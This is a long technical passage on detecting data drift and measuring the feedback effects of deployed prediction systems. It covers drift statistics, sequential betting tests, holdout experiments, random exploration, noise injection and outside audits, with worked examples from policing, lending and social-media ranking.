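The KS distance works well for quantities with a natural order, such as age or loan size. But both it and the index in its usual form cover only one column at a time, so they miss changes in how columns relate to each other, which is a serious gap. Suppose the initial records are split evenly between areas A and B, and half the records from each area concern drugs. Later, every drug record comes from A and every other record from B. Both columns are still split evenly, so the index and the KS distance are zero for each, even though area now determines whether a record concerns drugs. One remedy, which *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses alongside the index, is to compute a table of correlations between columns for each data set and measure the distance between the two tables.

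Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles all columns together. The analyst chooses a function $k$ that scores how similar two records are, usually from 1 for identical records down to nearly 0 for very different ones. Let $X$ and $X'$ be two records drawn at random from the initial data, and $Y$ and $Y'$ two drawn from the new batch. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(X,X') + \mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y).$$

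If the two data sets have the same distribution, records are as similar across them as within them, and the result is zero. In the example, the simplest similarity score is 1 for two records from the same area and 0 otherwise. Two initial records match 50% of the time, two new records match 58% of the time, and an initial record matches a new one 50% of the time, so the result is 0.5 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. When the data has many columns, the result depends heavily on the choice of similarity score, because a change in one column can be hard to detect when the others stay the same.

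The fourth method is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If it does no better than guessing on records it was not trained on, that classifier has detected no difference between the two data sets. The usual score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the classifier rates a random new record as more likely to be new than a random old one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A flexible classifier can detect changes in combinations of columns, and the analyst can look up which columns it relied on. A simple classifier may miss such changes. For example, logistic regression adds up the effect of each column, so it would score 0.5 on the drug example above unless the analyst added a column for the combination. The analyst has to remove dates and serial numbers before training, because they separate old records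 from new ones perfectly without showing whether anything else has changed.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) compared these methods over simulated 30-day periods, using a public data set with 14 columns and about 30,000 people. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages by up to 20 years, the KS test detected the change on up to 90% of days. A logistic regression classifier detected it on at most 46%, and MMD with its default similarity score almost never did. When the data had not changed, the stability index still raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, and on about 12 days with batches of 150. It raised no false alarms with batches of 300 or more. Ba's formula explains much of this, because with ten categories and a batch of 50, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18, close to Singh's alarm threshold of 0.2.

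Singh's ranking applies to a change in a single column, which suits the KS test. The ranking would reverse if the relation between columns changed, so a team is better off running both a measure for each column and one that covers all the columns together.

### Batches, totals and the frozen copy

The police force now adds the batch to its training data. The augmented data contain 10,000 records, a fifth of them from the batch. A's share of the records is now 54%, and every measure decreases.

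| Measure | New batch (70/30) against initial data | Augmented data (54/46) against initial data | Value if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 0.17 | 0.006 | 0 |
| KS distance | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0 |
| MMD², scoring 1 for the same area | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Classifier AUC | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.5 |

The KS distance falls to a fifth, matching the batch's share of the total. The stability index falls much further, to about one twenty-sixth, because for small changes it grows with the square of the difference. An analyst who compared only the totals would see an index of 0.006 and conclude that the distribution had not changed.

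The index for the augmented data rises slowly as batches are added. If every later batch also has 2,000 records and a 70/30 split, the index is only 0.084 after ten batches, when new records make up more than 70% of the total, and it passes 0.1 with the fourteenth. The index for the first batch alone was already above 0.1. The augmented data are still worth tracking because the next model is trained on them, but an early warning has to come from comparing each batch with the initial data. The chi-squared test above also applies only to individual batches, because the augmented data contain the initial data and the two are therefore not independent samples.

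The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose A's share of new records rises by two points a month, from 50% in the initial data to 70% in the tenth batch. The index between consecutive batches never exceeds 0.002, but the index between the tenth batch and the frozen copy of the initial data is 0.17. Similarly, a month-to-month comparison would miss the repair firm's loop, which settled at 20 minutes.

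If new batches are compared only with the frozen copy of the initial data, every batch after a permanent change, such as a new housing estate, will set off the alarm. Comparing each batch with the previous one shows when the change happened and whether another has followed. Batches should also cover whole cycles where possible. A police force that compares December with a full year of initial data will find a difference every December, so the previous December is a better match.

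### Tests for repeated looks

Checking every month makes a false alarm more likely than checking once. If nothing has changed and each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46% over a year and 95% over five years. Someone has to deal with each alarm. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) explains that simply making each test stricter is a poor solution because successive tests partly reuse the same data, so the correction is larger than necessary and real changes go unnoticed.

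An older approach, CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), dates from 1954. The analyst keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - c),$$

where $x_t$ is the latest deviation from normal and $c$ is an allowance for ordinary fluctuation, and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. If A's share is six points too high every month, the allowance is two points and the limit is 20, the total grows by four a month and passes the limit in the sixth. Small deviations that would never set off a single test thus add up. But as Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, point out, the usual guarantee for CUSUM concerns only the average time until a false alarm. If the monitor runs for long enough, a false alarm is certain.

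Recent work offers a stronger guarantee by imagining a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed, on terms that are fair if the claim is true. In the two-area example, one bet multiplies the money by 1.4 when the next record comes from A and by 0.6 when it comes from B. With an even split, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the gambler can get rich only by luck. The chance of *ever* reaching 20 times the starting money is then at most 1 in 20, by a 1939 theorem called Ville's inequality. The analyst can therefore check after every record for as long as the system runs, and raise an alarm at 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm over the whole period. If A's share rises to 70%, the money typically grows by about 8.6% per record and reaches 20 after about 36 records.

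The example assumes that the initial split was exactly even, but in practice the initial data are only a sample. If the true split had been 55/45 all along, the terms would favour the gambler, and the risk of a false alarm would be roughly 20% instead of at most 5%. Many earlier tests of this type tried to solve this by adding each new record to the reference sample. This brings back the problem of the 54/46 total, because the reference sample soon includes records from after the change, which makes later ones look normal. In *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) instead keep the reference sample fixed. They calculate its margin of error and tax every bet by that amount, so that only a deviation larger than the margin pays off.

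Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, also freeze the sample but avoid the tax. The $n$ frozen values divide the number line into $n+1$ gaps. If nothing has changed, the chance that new record number $t$ falls into gap $j$ is exactly

$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t},$$

where $N_j$ is the number of earlier new records in that gap. The gambler bets against these odds, which already allow for the fact that the frozen sample is only a sample.

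Kuang and Xia compared the tests on photographs, switching from clean images to artificially corrupted ones. With 20 clean images as the reference, their own test detected the change in 80% of trials after 28 corrupted images, while a test with a growing reference needed 176. Freezing the reference sample is not enough by itself. The test by Shaer and colleagues did not reach that detection rate within 5,000 images, because its penalty for so small a sample cancelled out the evidence it gained. With 50 clean images, it needed 94 corrupted images, while the test with a growing reference needed 40.

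A small initial sample also limits what later monitoring can detect. Kuang and Xia prove that if a test keeps its false alarm guarantee for every possible kind of data, its chance of ever detecting a change depends on the size of the frozen sample. By their formula, with 20 initial values and a shift of half a standard deviation, no such test can detect the shift more than about 72% of the time, even with unlimited new records. With 100 initial values, the limit is above 99.9%. This is a good reason to freeze all of the initial data rather than a convenient extract.

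Feedback loops often take months to build up, so it matters how a test performs when the change comes late. After placing the bet above through 1,000 records with no change, the simple gambler would have lost nearly everything and would then need about 1,100 records at 70/30 to set off the alarm. Liu and colleagues divide the starting money among many gamblers, each of whom begins to bet at a different time. The gambler who starts just after the change has lost nothing. That gambler holds only a small part of the money, which delays the alarm, but the extra delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In the example, the alarm would come after roughly 120 records, ignoring some smaller sources of delay. Liu and colleagues prove that no test with the same guarantee can avoid this logarithmic delay. In their experiments, after 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged observations, their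 test detected changes two to five times faster than earlier tests.

Another reason to run a monitor from the first day is that its signal can weaken as time passes after a change. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its betting test for whether predicted probabilities still match outcomes.

These guarantees all assume that, as long as nothing changes, records arrive independently from one fixed distribution. Crime records aren't independent, because one gang can commit 30 burglaries in a week, and the gambler would win on those too. Liu and colleagues, like Kuang and Xia, tested their methods on simulated numbers and corrupted images rather than on data from a feedback loop, so their detection times help rank the methods but don't show how soon a police force would be warned.

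### Subgroups and origin labels

An overall comparison can hide changes in opposite directions. If one hospital's patients get older and another's get younger, the age distribution of the whole group may stay the same. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) describes a scheme in which several clinics share one model but each has its own monitor, and the severity of drift at any time is the share of monitors that have detected it. Drift at every site suggests a common cause, such as a new version of the model, whereas drift at only one suggests a local cause. Each subgroup has fewer records than the whole group, however, so chance differences are larger. In Singh's experiment, splitting a day's batch among ten subgroups could easily have put the stability index back in the range where it raised an alarm every day.

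For feedback loops, the most useful way to split the data is by origin label. Suppose the 2,000 records in the police batch consist of 1,000 calls from residents, 500 from each area, and 1,000 finds by patrols, 900 in A and 100 in B. Area A then has 1,400 records and B has 600, or 70/30. The stability index against the initial data is 0 for the calls and 0.88 for the patrol finds, so the entire change is in the records that the forecast helped to create. If the calls had also shifted to 70/30, a real rise in crime in A would be a more likely explanation.

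The analyst can also use the stored selection probabilities to correct the counts. If patrols spent 90% of their shifts in A and 10% in B, dividing 900 by 0.9 and 100 by 0.1 gives 1,000 for each area. Patrols therefore found as much crime per shift in B as in A, and A's higher count reflects where the officers were. The corrected figure for B is uncertain, because each record there now counts ten times and a few chance finds would change the result. The correction also assumes that officers record offences in the same way in both areas. The calls are a fair comparison only if patrols don't affect who calls the police.

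### Lost variety

A loop can narrow the data without moving their average. A music service may keep recommending the same few hundred songs, for example, while the average song length, tempo and rating stay the same. An analyst can measure this with the entropy of the shares in a batch, turned into an effective number of categories:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big).$$

This measure equals the number of categories when all have equal shares. For the two areas, it is 2 at an even split, 1.84 at 70/30, 1.38 at 90/10, and 1 when all records come from one area. A simpler measure is coverage, the share of catalogue items that appear at least once in a batch. Because a bigger batch includes more rare items by chance, coverage is comparable only between samples of the same size. For numerical columns, the analyst can track the ratio of the new batch's standard deviation to that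 of the initial data.

Sequential tests need a version designed to detect symmetric changes. The basic test by Kuang and Xia checks whether new values tend to rank above or below the frozen ones, so equal changes in both tails cancel out. In three simulations of such changes, one with a wider spread and two with heavier-tailed shapes, this test and the one by Shaer and colleagues detected almost none of the changes within 1,000 records. A variant that scores each value by its distance from the middle of the frozen sample detected nearly all of them. Its formula also gives a clear signal, with the opposite sign, when the spread narrows. Splitting the betting money equally between the basic test and this variant covers both shifts and symmetric changes, with little loss of sensitivity.

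### When the error falls

A fall in prediction error can be a symptom of a feedback loop, as *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) showed in a simulation. Most teams already monitor prediction error, but they usually treat a fall as good news.

The simulation used the Boston housing data, a standard set of house descriptions and prices. A model trained on the first 30% of the houses estimated the price of each further house. With probability $p$, the buyer and seller relied on the estimate; otherwise the house sold at its original price. When they relied on it, Khritankov drew the logarithm of the sale price from a bell curve centred on the estimate. The variance of the curve was $s$ times the model's mean squared error, so a small $s$ meant that people stuck closely to the estimate. Each sale replaced the oldest record in the data.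 After every 20 sales, in the runs shown, Khritankov refitted the model on three quarters of the current data and scored it on the remaining quarter.

The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in prices that a model accounts for, where 1 is a perfect score. Khritankov tried a simple linear model and a more flexible one based on decision trees. For both, $R^2$ rose towards 1 over successive rounds and the average error shrank. The linear model started out worse but overtook the other after several rounds. $R^2$ rose faster when more people relied on the estimates. When fewer than half did, it did not always reach 1 and could fall, because the randomly drawn prices added noise.

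Neither model had learned anything new about houses. The held-out records used for scoring came from the same altered data as the training records, and many of their prices were earlier estimates with a little noise added. In the extreme case where everyone relies on the estimate and $s$ is 0.3, prices scatter around the estimates with 30% of the previous squared error. The next model's error is therefore roughly 30% of the first one's, and the errors of the two models after that are roughly 9% and 3%. The estimates and prices converge on each other regardless of what the houses would have sold for without the model.

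Later theoretical work supports this. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, show that the distribution of a model's errors in such a loop can collapse to a spike at zero or spread out without limit, depending on the conditions. In experiments on synthetic data, they tracked the share of errors smaller than a fixed amount, which any team that logs predictions and outcomes could also do. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model in which the algorithm underestimates its own error, sellers rely on it too much, and sale prices can become unrelated to what buyers would have paid without it. Both papers rely on models and simulations, as does Khritankov's earlier paper. Khritankov writes that the proposed checks still need testing on real systems.

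One check that takes little work is to refit a simple baseline model on each new batch in the same way and track its score. A fixed method should not get better at predicting the same kind of data, so a steady improvement suggests that the data are becoming more like the predictions. A housing market can also become more predictable for outside reasons, for instance if developers build hundreds of identical flats. A second check is to score every new model on a slice of the frozen initial data as well as on new records. If the error falls on the new records but not on the frozen ones, the loop may be causing the improvement. Some rise in error on the frozen records is normal, though, because old prices go out of date.

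Khritankov's result also shows a weakness in a popular type of monitor. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model* and the more recent *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) propose tests that raise an alarm only when a model's error or other measured risk rises. This spares staff alarms about the many changes in data that are harmless. In the house-price loop, however, such a monitor tracking prediction error would never have raised an alarm. A team that uses one should add a second alarm for error that falls without explanation.

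### Unknown causes and poor standards

None of these measures identifies the cause of a change. An index of 0.17 could result from the forecast, a real rise in crime, a new police station or a programming mistake that assigns some of B's records to A. Some monitors sort changes by type. *WATCH*, a betting-based method from 2025, adapts to mild changes in the inputs. When a change is harmful, it distinguishes inputs unlike any in the earlier data from a new relation between inputs and outcomes. This helps a developer decide how to repair a model, but the AI system or something else could have caused either type of change. A triage system that affects which patients arrive changes the inputs. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, a model that predicts readmissions may prompt follow-up care that prevents them, which changes the relation between a patient's condition and the outcome. An ageing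 population could also change the inputs, and a new drug could also change the relation.

The origin labels narrow down the possible causes of drift, as the police example showed. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* proposes a detector for drift that a model itself has caused. Its tests used synthetic and partly synthetic data. Firmer conclusions about cause usually require a comparison with a holdout group.

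The other weakness is that all the measures above use the initial data as the standard, and those data may have been wrong from the start. If 70% of crime really happens in A and the initial records showed 50% because officers used to neglect the area, the index of 0.17 reflects a correction. A worse problem is that the index can miss an error that was present from the start. In the FRA simulation where patrols started at 20/80 and the forecast copied past shares, the split never changed, although both districts had the same amount of crime. A comparison with the initial patrol split would have given an index of zero every week.

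*Designing Data* (Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues, 2023) proposes that developers write down the distributions they expect, broken down by group, before they collect any data, and then plot incoming records against them. The expected shares could come from outside figures, such as a census of the area a lender serves or, for a police force, a survey of crime victims. The team can then compute the same index for each batch against both the frozen copy of the initial data and the outside figures. A batch that moves away from the initial data and towards the outside figures is probably an improvement, while one that moves away from both needs attention first.

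Expectations can be wrong too, and they cover only the groups that someone thought to list. Hopkins and colleagues interviewed 24 practitioners at a large technology company, and nearly all described this difficulty. One asked, "how do we know who and what is missing?" Another said that the people who had problems with a product didn't show up in its data because they didn't like using it.

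## Measuring what the algorithm does to its environment

Comparing data sets shows how far the data have drifted. Estimating how much of the drift the system caused requires an estimate of $m_t^{*}$, the value that a figure such as the default rate would have had in period $t$ without the system. The most reliable estimate comes from cases randomly assigned to be handled without the system. An organisation that can't assign cases randomly has to use places that got the system later, the period before deployment, or figures that someone else collects, all of which require stronger assumptions.

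### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a set of people, places or cases that an organisation keeps free of the system's influence. If the organisation picks the group at random, the group differs from the rest at the start only by chance, and outside events such as a recession affect both equally. The later gap between them estimates the performative effect, $m_t - m_t^{*}$, even if nobody knows what else changed in the meantime.

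Twitter (now X) set up a holdout group when it introduced personalised ranking in 2016. A random 1% of all accounts worldwide kept the old home timeline, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. A random 4% with the ranked timeline served as the comparison group. Twitter randomly assigned new accounts when they signed up, and all assignments were permanent. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) analysed the results four years into the experiment, when the holdout group included nearly two million daily active accounts.

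They compared how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given set, such as all tweets by one party's politicians. If $r_1$ is the share of people who did so with the ranked timeline and $r_0$ the share with the old one, then

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{r_1}{r_0} - 1.$$

If 10% of people with the old timeline and 25% of people with the ranked one see a party's tweets, the amplification is 150%. Huszár and colleagues applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to mid-August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, but by very different amounts. In Canada the increase was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, and in the United Kingdom it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing party in every country except Germany,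 where the difference was not statistically significant.

When they measured each politician separately, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose two politicians from the same party each go from 50 readers to 100. If they share all their readers both before and after the increase, their party's reach also doubles, from 50 to 100. If they start with the same 50 readers but end with none in common, the party's reach quadruples, from 50 to 200. An organisation should therefore decide whether it cares about individuals or groups before looking at the results.

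Twitter excluded the holdout group's data from the training sets for its ranking models, but regularly tested the models' predictions on that group. This gave the company test data that the ranked timeline had influenced only indirectly. But holdout members still received personalised search results, notifications and follow suggestions, so the experiment measured only the effect of ranking the home timeline. The ranking also changed over the years, partly because Twitter used differences between the groups to improve it. And the study covers only half of the feedback loop, because it measured what people saw but not how their reactions changed the data for the next model. The company could have studied the other half by comparing what the two groups later posted and liked.

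A holdout's results depend on when it begins. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment they ran in 2023 without X's cooperation. They randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the experiment. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 11.7% of those assigned to the algorithm followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The people assigned to the algorithm also gave more conservative answers about policy priorities and current events. Switching the algorithm off for people who had already been using it had no comparable effect, and about 10% of them followed a conservative account either way.

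Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference partly by the accounts that people started following because of the algorithm and kept following after it was gone. Participants had chosen their original feeds themselves, so other differences between the two kinds of user may also have contributed. If a company creates a holdout group by switching off a long-running system for some users, the system's lasting effects could remain in that group, and the company could find no gap. Twitter's own holdout avoids this problem because its members never had the ranked timeline.

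### How many cases a holdout needs

Suppose a lender wants to know whether its scorecard has raised the default rate from 10% to 12%. By convention, it accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size. With equal groups, the number of cases needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\big]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2},$$

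where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. This gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 cases per group. If the lender makes 500 loans a month and splits them evenly, it needs more than 15 months of lending, plus the time until it knows who defaulted.

The number of cases needed grows quickly as the effect shrinks. To detect a rise from 10% to 11%, the lender needs about 14,700 cases per group. The lender can use a small holdout group, but this requires more cases in total. If the holdout contains 5% of cases, it needs about 1,900, and the lender needs about 37,500 altogether. A small organisation may never get that many, and it learns very little from finding no significant difference in a few hundred cases.

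### When the holdout group shares an environment

The calculation assumes that the system affects only the cases it handles. This is false on a social network, because people in the holdout group read posts that others found through the ranked timeline. Huszár and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that it made the two groups more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect. For example, if a system raises a rate by 2 points among its users and by half a point in the holdout group, the measured gap is only 1.5 points.

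Contamination can also exaggerate an effect. A police force with a fixed number of officers can send more to some areas only by taking them from others. If the force follows the forecast by moving patrols out of the holdout areas, discoveries there fall below what they would have been without the forecast, and the gap in discoveries between the holdout areas and the rest overstates what the forecast added. The force can partly guard against this by also tracking total discoveries across the city.

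A common remedy is to assign whole neighbourhoods, schools or regions, so that most contacts happen within a group. But cases from one neighbourhood resemble each other, so each additional one provides less information. If a neighbourhood supplies $k$ cases and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number of cases grows by a factor of about

$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

With 100 cases per neighbourhood and a correlation of just 0.02, the factor is 2.98. Detecting the rise from 10% to 12% then takes about 11,400 cases per group, or 228 neighbourhoods in all. Berlin, with 138 subdistricts, would not have enough. Systems that affect a whole city or market at once may leave no clean holdout group.

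### Random exploration

A holdout group shows how a system affects the cases it handles. It may not show outcomes for cases the system rejects, since the old procedure applied to the holdout group may have rejected the same people. To fill this gap, an organisation can accept a small, random share of the cases the model would normally reject.

Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, show why ordinary retraining may never fill this gap. They simulated a new bank that breaks even if 70% of its loans are repaid. The bank knows its applicants' credit scores, but not how likely people with each score are to repay. It first lends to everyone above a cut-off score, then fits a model to the 10,000 resulting records. When the first cut-off was 650 or higher on a scale from 300 to 820, the next model's decisions were essentially useless,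 however much data the bank collected. Lower cut-offs could lead to nearly ideal decisions.

Kilbertus and colleagues also prove a more general result about repeated retraining. Suppose the first rule is too strict, and the learning method changes its decisions only when it finds errors in its training data. If the model makes no errors on the people it accepted, retraining won't lead it to accept anyone else, so it will never reach the best rule, even if that rule is a simple cut-off the model could represent.

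Their remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval and to record that chance. Suppose a lender approves 2% of the 10,000 applicants below its cut-off at random. Each of these 200 borrowers then stands for 50 applicants. If $\pi_i$ is borrower $i$'s chance of approval, $y_i$ is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, and $c$ is the break-even rate, the estimated profit per applicant from approving all $N$ people below the cut-off is

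$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \text{ approved}} \frac{y_i - c}{\pi_i}.$$

Suppose 120 of the 200 repay. With $c = 0.7$, a repaid loan earns 0.3 units and a default costs 0.7, so the sum is (120 × 0.3 − 80 × 0.7) / 0.02, or −1,000, which is an average loss of 0.1 units for each of the 10,000 applicants. The cut-off was right for the group as a whole, and the lender knows this from people it would otherwise never have observed. But suppose 50 of the 200 were just below the cut-off, and 38 of them (76%) repaid. That is above the break-even rate, which suggests that the cut-off is slightly too high. The margin of error is 12 points either way, so the lender should collect more cases before moving the cut-off.

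Learning this costs 20 units, because the 200 loans lost an average of 0.1 each. In practice, the losses can be large. The random approvals at Monedo, the fintech company described earlier, led to about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. Defaults also hurt borrowers, leaving them with a debt and a damaged credit record.

An organisation can reduce the cost by exploring less where it expects the worst results. Kilbertus and colleagues suggest a policy that approves everyone the model expects to repay and randomly approves some of the others. They also point out that a fixed rule, such as approving every $n$-th application, can replace the random draw. But if the chance of approval is very small, the estimates become unreliable, because each approved borrower then represents hundreds of people. The calculation also fails if loan officers quietly cancel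 some of the random approvals, because the recorded chances are then wrong.

Random approval corrects for selective labels, but not for every kind of feedback loop. It provides no data on people who have stopped applying. Kilbertus and colleagues also assume that the decision determines only whether an outcome occurs, not what the outcome is. If a high interest rate pushes borrowers into default, the lender has to vary the rate at random as well to measure that effect.

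### Adding noise to the predictions

Some systems are so embedded in other software that nobody knows what should happen if they are switched off, even for a small group. In *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013) propose a method for such cases and try it on a predictive model in a search engine. One of their examples is a model that predicts whether a search result is news. If the search engine features the results that the model predicts are news, people click on them more, and the model may then rate them as even more newsworthy.

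The method is to add a small random number $\nu$ to each prediction before using it, and later check whether the next prediction for the same item depends on that number. Today's and tomorrow's predictions are nearly always correlated, for many reasons. But nothing except feedback can link tomorrow's prediction to random noise. In the simplest case, the strength of the feedback is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_{t+1}, \nu_t)}{\operatorname{Var}(\nu_t)},$$

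where $\hat y_{t+1}$ is the next prediction. A result of 0.3 means that raising today's prediction by one point raises tomorrow's by 0.3.

The same calculation works with outcomes. In the earlier repair firm example, technicians adjust their pace to the predicted time. If the firm adds noise with a standard deviation of one minute to its predictions and finds a slope of 0.5, then half of any change in the prediction carries over to the job time. Because the slope is below 1, the firm can also expect the loop to settle. If job times vary by about 5 minutes, the firm needs about 10,000 jobs to measure the slope with a standard error of 0.05. Doubling the standard deviation of the noise reduces this to 2,500. But more noise also makes the predictions worse for everyone who uses them, as *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out.

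Adding noise also shows only the effect of small changes. In lending, a slight change to a score alters the decision only for applicants near the cut-off, so the test gives no information about people far below it. The test's great advantage is that the team doesn't need to know in advance where the feedback loop runs. It may be the only practical experiment for a network of models that feed into one another.

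### Is it right to withhold a useful system?

Organisations often object that a holdout group deprives people of a benefit, but this objection is weaker than it seems when nobody has measured the benefit. In the Mexican credit-card trial, for example, lower interest rates prevented far fewer defaults than regulators had predicted. People in a holdout group also usually get the existing procedure rather than nothing. In the Los Angeles policing trial, officers always had a map, drawn by either an algorithm or an analyst according to random assignment.

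The objection is much stronger once there is good evidence of a large benefit. An organisation can limit the harm by setting an end date, or by using a betting test, described earlier, which lets it check the results after every case and stop as soon as the difference is clear. It can also vary something less important than access to the system, such as the threshold for an alert. Hospitals will often need such compromises, because once a patient is treated, they can't observe whether the outcome the model predicted would have happened without treatment.

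Random exploration raises its own ethical problem. Kilbertus and colleagues call releasing defendants by coin flip unacceptable and say that chance decisions in criminal justice need a broader ethical debate. Assigning a small share of patrols at random is easier to defend, provided that officers in the randomly chosen areas behave as they would anywhere else. It also keeps some records coming from areas that police would otherwise stop patrolling because of the forecast.

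### Staggered roll-out

Few organisations can install a system everywhere at once. If they randomise the order, the places still waiting serve as a temporary holdout group, and no place has to go without the system permanently.

Suppose a lender introduces a scorecard in half its branches in January and in the rest in July. By June, the default rate has risen from 10% to 14% in the January branches and from 11% to 14% in the others. The rate rose by four percentage points in the first group and three in the second, so the scorecard's estimated effect is an increase of one percentage point. Analysts call this comparison "difference in differences". It allows the two groups to start at different levels, but assumes that their default rates would have risen equally without the scorecard. Records from earlier years can make this assumption more or less believable, but can't prove it.

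The assumption is most doubtful when managers choose the order. They may begin with the branches that have just had their worst year, and those would probably have improved anyway. The branches can also influence each other. If the July branches receive a model trained on records from the January branches, they get a different system from the first group.

A feedback loop is also hard to measure because its effect can grow. Suppose the scorecard adds one point to the default rate in every half-year of use. From July to December, the new branches gain their first point while the January branches gain their second. Because both rise equally, an analyst who uses the January branches as the comparison group finds no effect. Only branches still waiting for the scorecard make a fair comparison, and none remain once the rollout is complete. An organisation that suspects a slow loop should therefore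 delay the rollout in a few places until much later.

### Before-and-after series

If the system started everywhere at once, the organisation can only compare the period before deployment with the period after. A simple comparison of two averages would count any existing trend as an effect. A better approach is to fit a line to a long series of monthly figures and let it change at the deployment date $T$:

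$$m_t = a + bt + c\,I_t + d\,(t-T)\,I_t + e_t.$$

Here $I_t$ is 0 before deployment and 1 afterwards, $b$ is the trend before deployment, $c$ is the jump at deployment, $d$ is the change in the trend, and $e_t$ is random variation. A loop that builds up gradually will appear mainly in $d$, so an analyst who tests only for a jump may miss it.

This design makes the strong assumptions that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else changed at about the same time. Wager and colleagues list trends, mean reversion and random fluctuation among the things that can be mistaken for feedback. Mean reversion is the tendency of unusually high or low figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. It is a particular danger here because organisations often buy a new system after a bad year. New software may also record events differently, causing a jump in the data even if the events themselves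 have not changed.

Retraining dates provide a further check. If the model affects the data, the figures may shift each time a new version goes into use, whereas the effects of a recession would not be expected to follow the retraining schedule. Suppose a team has 36 monthly figures, which give 35 month-to-month changes, and retrained the model four times in that period. If the retraining dates were unrelated to the data, the chance that at least three of the four coincided with the four largest changes would be about 1 in 420.

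That calculation works only if the team set the retraining dates without looking at the data. Many teams retrain when a drift alarm goes off, so the change in the data causes the retraining. A regular schedule has a different weakness. If a bank updates its model at the end of every quarter, the update coincides with everything else the bank does then. Choosing the dates at random within each quarter solves both problems with almost no extra work. Even so, a series with no jumps doesn't rule out a loop, because a frozen model can still shape its data, and a new version similar to the old one may make no visible difference.

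### Measures from outside

All these designs can mislead if the system also affects how the outcome gets recorded. More patrols lead to more crime records even when crime hasn't increased. A holdout experiment would correctly show that the forecast raised *recorded* crime, but not whether it changed crime itself.

A survey of crime victims can help because it includes incidents that the sampled households never reported. Suppose area A's share of burglary records rises from 50% to 70%, while its share in the survey stays at 50%. The extra records then probably reflect where the police looked. If both shares rise, burglary itself has probably shifted towards A, although the survey cannot show whether the patrols contributed.

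The weakness of such surveys is that they find few victims. If 2% of households suffer a burglary in a year, a survey of 5,000 households finds about 100 victims, and the estimate of A's share has a margin of error of 10 points. A survey of this size can distinguish a share of 50% from one of 70%, but not from one of 55%. Drug offences usually have no victim to survey, so the Oakland researchers had to use public-health data instead.

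Independent audits are another outside measure, and some don't need the company's permission. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, built a browser extension that rearranged search results on the user's screen, choosing the arrangement at random for each search. In five months they collected about 57,000 searches from more than 80 people. Moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When the extension also added advertisements or shopping boxes, clicks fell by 66%. The volunteers were few and may not have been typical users, but because the arrangements were random, it is hard to attribute these effects to anything else.

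A simpler kind of audit compares two versions of a service for the same users. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) counts how often an account appears in people's ranked Twitter timelines and subtracts how often it appears in their chronological ones. By this measure, Elon Musk received far more amplification than any other account. This approach needs no holdout group, but it can miss older effects. If ranking led someone to follow an account last year, that account now appears in both timelines, and the subtraction removes that effect. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues suggests that this happens. They measured political attitudes through the survey company YouGov, so their main outcomes didn't depend on X's records.

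### Performative power

The designs so far measure what a system has done. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a measure of how much a company *could* do by changing its algorithm. Number the people who use the service from 1 to $n$. Let $z_i$ be person $i$'s data now, and $z_i^f$ the data that would appear if the company made change $f$. Performative power is

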